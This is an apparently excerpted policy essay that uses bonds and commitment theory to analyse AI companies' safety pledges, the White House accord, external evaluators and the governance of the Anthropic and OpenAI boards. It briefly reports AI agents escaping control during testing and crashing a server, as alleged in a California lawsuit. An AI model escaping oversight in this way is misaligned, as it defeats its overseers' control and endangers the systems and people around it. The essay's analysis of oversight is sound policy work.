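The agency can also collect only for a breach it can prove. If a firm that cheated could persuade an arbitrator half the time that the valve was damaged on its way to the second laboratory, its expected loss would fall by half, and the necessary re-audit rate would double to 10%. If the firm promised only to "test with due care", the agency might never be able to prove a breach, in which case no bond would be large enough to deter cheating.

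In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Tech Brew relays a *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Even if OpenAI had posted a bond to back the pledge, outsiders would have struggled to claim it because they couldn't see how the company divided its computing power.

Some harms are larger than any bond. This matters less for deliberate cheating, because someone deciding whether to cheat compares the bond with the bribe, not the harm. It matters a great deal for carelessness, because the firm, like an insurer with limited capital, has little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. Anthropic has told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could get insurance to cover, according to International Business Times Australia's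 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Finally, an agency that is short of money could cheat by falsely declaring a breach and keeping the bond. A firm that puts the chance of this at 10% a year expects to lose 6 a year on a bond of 60, even if it is honest, so the bond may drive away the firms the agency wants. The agency can reassure them by having a bank hold the money, letting a third laboratory rule on disputes, and sending any forfeited bond to a hospital burns unit instead of its own budget. The test rig has an advantage over cash here, because the best hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but useless to the party that holds it.

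### A delegate stricter than its principal

The agency's own promises may not be credible either. Suppose it warns that it will block any heater with a cheap valve. A manufacturer fits cheap valves anyway and delivers the heaters just before winter. The agency counts the cold homes that would result from blocking them as a loss of 10, and the accidents that would result from clearing them as a loss of 6, so it clears them. The manufacturer foresaw this, so it uses cheap valves every year, and the agency loses 6 each time.

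Kenneth Rogoff analysed the same difficulty in monetary policy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government that promises low inflation is tempted to let prices rise faster once workers have agreed their wages on that basis, because this makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while. Workers expect this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs.

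Rogoff showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Workers believe this banker's promise to keep inflation low, and inflation falls. But the banker will do too little for employment after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The banker should therefore put more weight on inflation than society does, but not unlimited weight.

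The agency could likewise appoint a firm that weighs accidents twice as heavily as the agency does. The firm counts clearing dangerous heaters as a loss of 12 and blocking them as a loss of 10, so it blocks them. Manufacturers know this and fit sound valves. Suppose that one year in ten, a supplier's mistake makes the heaters dangerous anyway. The firm then blocks them, and the agency loses 10 when it would have preferred to clear them and lose 6. The agency still loses an average of only 1 a year instead of 6.

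A much stricter firm could do worse. If an exceptionally cold winter raised the harm from a shortage to 30, the agency would want to clear the heaters, and so would the firm that counts the harm from accidents double. A firm that counted it ten times over would put it at 60, refuse to clear the heaters, and leave people without heat.

This is an exception to the ally principle, and it works only if the agency can't overrule the firm when winter comes. But the agency also needs to be able to dismiss a firm that proves exploitative. A contract can provide both protections by allowing dismissal for specified misconduct, such as hiding a failed test, but not for an unwelcome verdict. Someone other than the agency should decide whether the misconduct happened.

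### Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators

To judge whether an AI company's promise binds it, it helps to ask who can change the promise, who would know if the company broke it, and what consequences the company would face.

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI could change this pledge on its own. The agreements it signed in November gave four assessors much narrower access. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting, they can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance and must involve management before talking to anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

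Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It plans an eight-week assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with broader access, and has provisionally agreed to have METR conduct a wider study of its monitoring. OpenAI may still do what Altman promised, but a company can describe almost any shortfall as a first phase unless its promise includes a date.

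The shortfall is easy to see, because OpenAI and the assessors published many of the terms. OpenAI has faced some criticism for it but has lost no money. Altman could have made a stronger commitment by promising not to release the next model until evaluators confirmed that they had the access he described. The release would then have served as a hostage that OpenAI values but the evaluators have no use for.

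### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

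The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore pick a lenient auditor and still comply. None of the four measures includes publishing the auditor's findings, so the board could learn of a breach without the public knowing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

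The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. A written warning also makes it harder for a committee to claim later that it didn't know, and a court might treat the warning as evidence of negligence.

Companies may also face legal penalties for voluntary promises if they use them to reassure the public. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered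 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants $2,500 in penalties from each defendant for each violation, and says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently and impose much higher penalties. The state is also asking it to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

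A company that expects to be penalized for breaking its promises may make weaker ones. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, compared two of the company's safety documents. OpenAI wrote the newer one to comply with laws including California's SB 53, under which it can be penalized for not following the document. The older one commits OpenAI to work with outside testers and to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability. The newer one omits the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The comparison shows which promises OpenAI was prepared to make when breaking them could lead to a penalty. It doesn't show that OpenAI intends to break the older promises, since a cautious lawyer would have advised the same omissions.

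### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

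The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. This view is common in the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic has since told investors much the same. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

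Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new condition, Anthropic need not pause when the race is close, which is also when it has the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. But it changed its policy openly, which is better than leaving a promise in place and ignoring it.

The old pledge wasn't credible to begin with, because Anthropic could rewrite it and had more reason to do so as competition increased. Suppose two companies value the possible outcomes like this:

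| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Now suppose each posts a bond of 2, which it forfeits if it continues while its rival pauses. If the rival pauses, continuing would then earn only 2, less than the 3 from pausing, so each company would rather pause too. If the rival continues, the company can also continue without losing its bond, so neither has to fear being left behind.

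Bonds don't guarantee a pause, because two companies will both continue if each expects the other to. Someone must also be able to verify that a company has paused, and the value of winning the race may exceed any bond a company could post. But a conditional promise of this kind at least removes the reason Anthropic had for dropping its own.

### Outsiders with power inside a developer

A company can make its promises harder to change by giving someone else part of the decision, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. OpenAI's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and the company signed when OpenAI restructured. Anthropic's listing documents describe its terms, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains how those terms divide the seats on its board.

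| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five trustees | Board of 11, nine of whom also sit on the company's board |
| Company directors they appoint | Three of seven; a fourth if a board committee agrees | All |
| Power over releases | Only through the directors they elect | Safety committee can halt a release |
| Who can change the terms | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | The Foundation, after giving California 21 days' notice |
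| Financial interest in the company | None | About a quarter of its stock |

Anthropic's founders are likely to control the committee that must approve the fourth director. The Trust's majority therefore depends on a director the founders accept, and the founders can also prevent the Trust from removing that director. The directors the Trust elects don't have to vote as the trustees would like.

The terms have also changed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan for the trustees to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one way for stockholders to amend the arrangement before the listing required 75% of the relevant votes, and the threshold later rose to 85%.

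Anthropic's listing documents give its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' special voting shares disappear. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, the Trust resembles a central banker whom the government can overrule, because it is weakest on the decisions where the founders most want their own way.

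The Trust has selected directors and advises the company's leaders, but it is not publicly known to have removed a director or defeated the founders. The two sides may have agreed, or the trustees may have avoided a dispute they expected to lose. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has stronger powers on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI therefore can't rewrite these promises alone, the way Anthropic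 rewrote its pause pledge.

The protection doesn't stop the Foundation from choosing to give up its control. It would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days in advance, and he could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, but he could still go to court. Not For Private Gain objected to the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

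The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company hadn't resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The committee's power to halt a release was little help against the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Not For Private Gain says that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its tests three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them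 oversee the company. Like the FAA with Boeing, the committee may have formal authority over decisions it doesn't hear about in time.

The Foundation's independence is also limited. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, it met the minimum requirement on 9 September, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also has a financial reason for leniency that Anthropic's trustees don't have, because it owns nearly $200 billion in OpenAI stock. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would have about $20 billion less for its charitable work.

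In November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman, but he was soon back in charge. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove him, came to regret it and voted to reinstate him, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered to take in Altman and other employees. The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't stop the staff from following him. Like the heater agency, a board that may have to use such a power needs a replacement ready and enough people willing to work for that replacement.
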